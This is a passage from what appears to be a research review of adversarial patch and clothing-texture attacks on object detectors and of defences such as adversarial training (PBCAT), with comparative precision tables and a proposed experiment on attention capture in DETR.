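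Defences based on the image alone are still improving. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, search for unusual detail and edges, but only around boxes that the detector would normally discard. They argue that attacks usually push the detector's confidence in a hidden person below a threshold such as 0.5 but not below 0.1, so a low-confidence box still marks where to look. If that is right, attacks often only weaken the evidence for the person. An attacker who knows about this defence could try to push the confidence lower still.

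### Training that needs no explanation

Adversarial training makes a detector more robust by training it on attacked images, and it requires no theory of why the attacks work. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues used it to protect Faster R-CNN from patches and clothing textures.

During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random place inside its box. The method divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where the detector's error is most sensitive to pixel changes. It also adds a faint perturbation of at most 4/255 to the whole image. To save time, it uses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the detector.

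The table compares the result with other defences by average precision for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. All the attacks were adaptive. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are clothing textures.

| Defence | No attack | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Feature-norm clipping | 96.8 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Patch-feature energy | 96.2 | 47.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
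| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on bounded perturbations only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Filtering unusual activations again helped against patches but hardly at all against textures. Jedi showed the same pattern, although Zheng and colleagues had found it relatively robust. The property Jedi detects may be harder to avoid in a small patch than in a texture that covers a whole person. An explanation that supports a repair for one kind of attack shouldn't be extended to another without testing.

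PBCAT protected the detection of people much better against all three attacks, and lost less than one point on clean photographs. Training is therefore a better choice than repairs based on internal evidence for anyone who only wants a robust detector. But it is hard to tell from the training why it works. Training with ordinary square patches alone left precision at 35.4 against patches, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the faint perturbation during training raised this to 72.8, even though the attack didn't include one. Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbation helps because it covers the whole image while leaving enough of each object visible to learn from, but they didn't examine what changed inside the detector.

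The results on other detectors are even harder to explain. With PBCAT, the single-stage detector FCOS scored 55.1 against AdvTexture and 26.0 against AdvCaT. The transformer-based DN-DETR showed the opposite pattern, scoring 16.8 against AdvTexture and 56.8 against AdvCaT. The accuracy figures don't explain this difference, so an engineer couldn't use them to predict how a third detector would perform. Comparing the activations of the two trained detectors under both textures would be a good use of the methods that researchers have so far applied mostly to undefended networks.

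New attacks can also overcome adversarial training. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained YOLOv10 on patches and then optimized new patches against the retrained detector. Later versions of the detector were more robust than earlier ones, but the newest patches still did more harm than a plain grey square. Combining adversarial training with other defences may help. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that adding its frequency-based defence made adversarially trained classifiers more robust to patches for every target class tested. The same defence raised the precision of RF-DETR, a recent transformer-based detector, from 72.7 to 89.2 under a patch attack.

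### Predicting what an adaptive attacker can still do

A good explanation should predict how much damage an attacker can do after a repair. The results on DETR allow such a prediction. Lovisotto and colleagues tested the ResNet-101 version and found that an ordinary patch left mAP at about 32, while a patch that captures attention in the first encoder layer left it at about 2. To test the prediction, a researcher could limit how much attention any one token receives from all the others in that layer, then optimize new patches against the modified detector.

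If captured attention accounts for the difference between the two patches, the new patches should leave mAP at around 32. A score near 2 would mean either that the limit was too loose or that the attacker had found another equally harmful method, and the attention maps would help to distinguish these cases. A score well above 32 would suggest that the ordinary patch had also relied at least partly on captured attention.

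The experiment would first have to show that the limit does no harm on clean images. In the robot-control model, constantly suppressing the chosen feature did so much damage that the method's failure under attack wasn't evidence against that feature. The same could happen in DETR if some tokens normally need a lot of attention. If the limit lowered mAP on clean images to 30, the test would be useless even if captured attention were the correct explanation.
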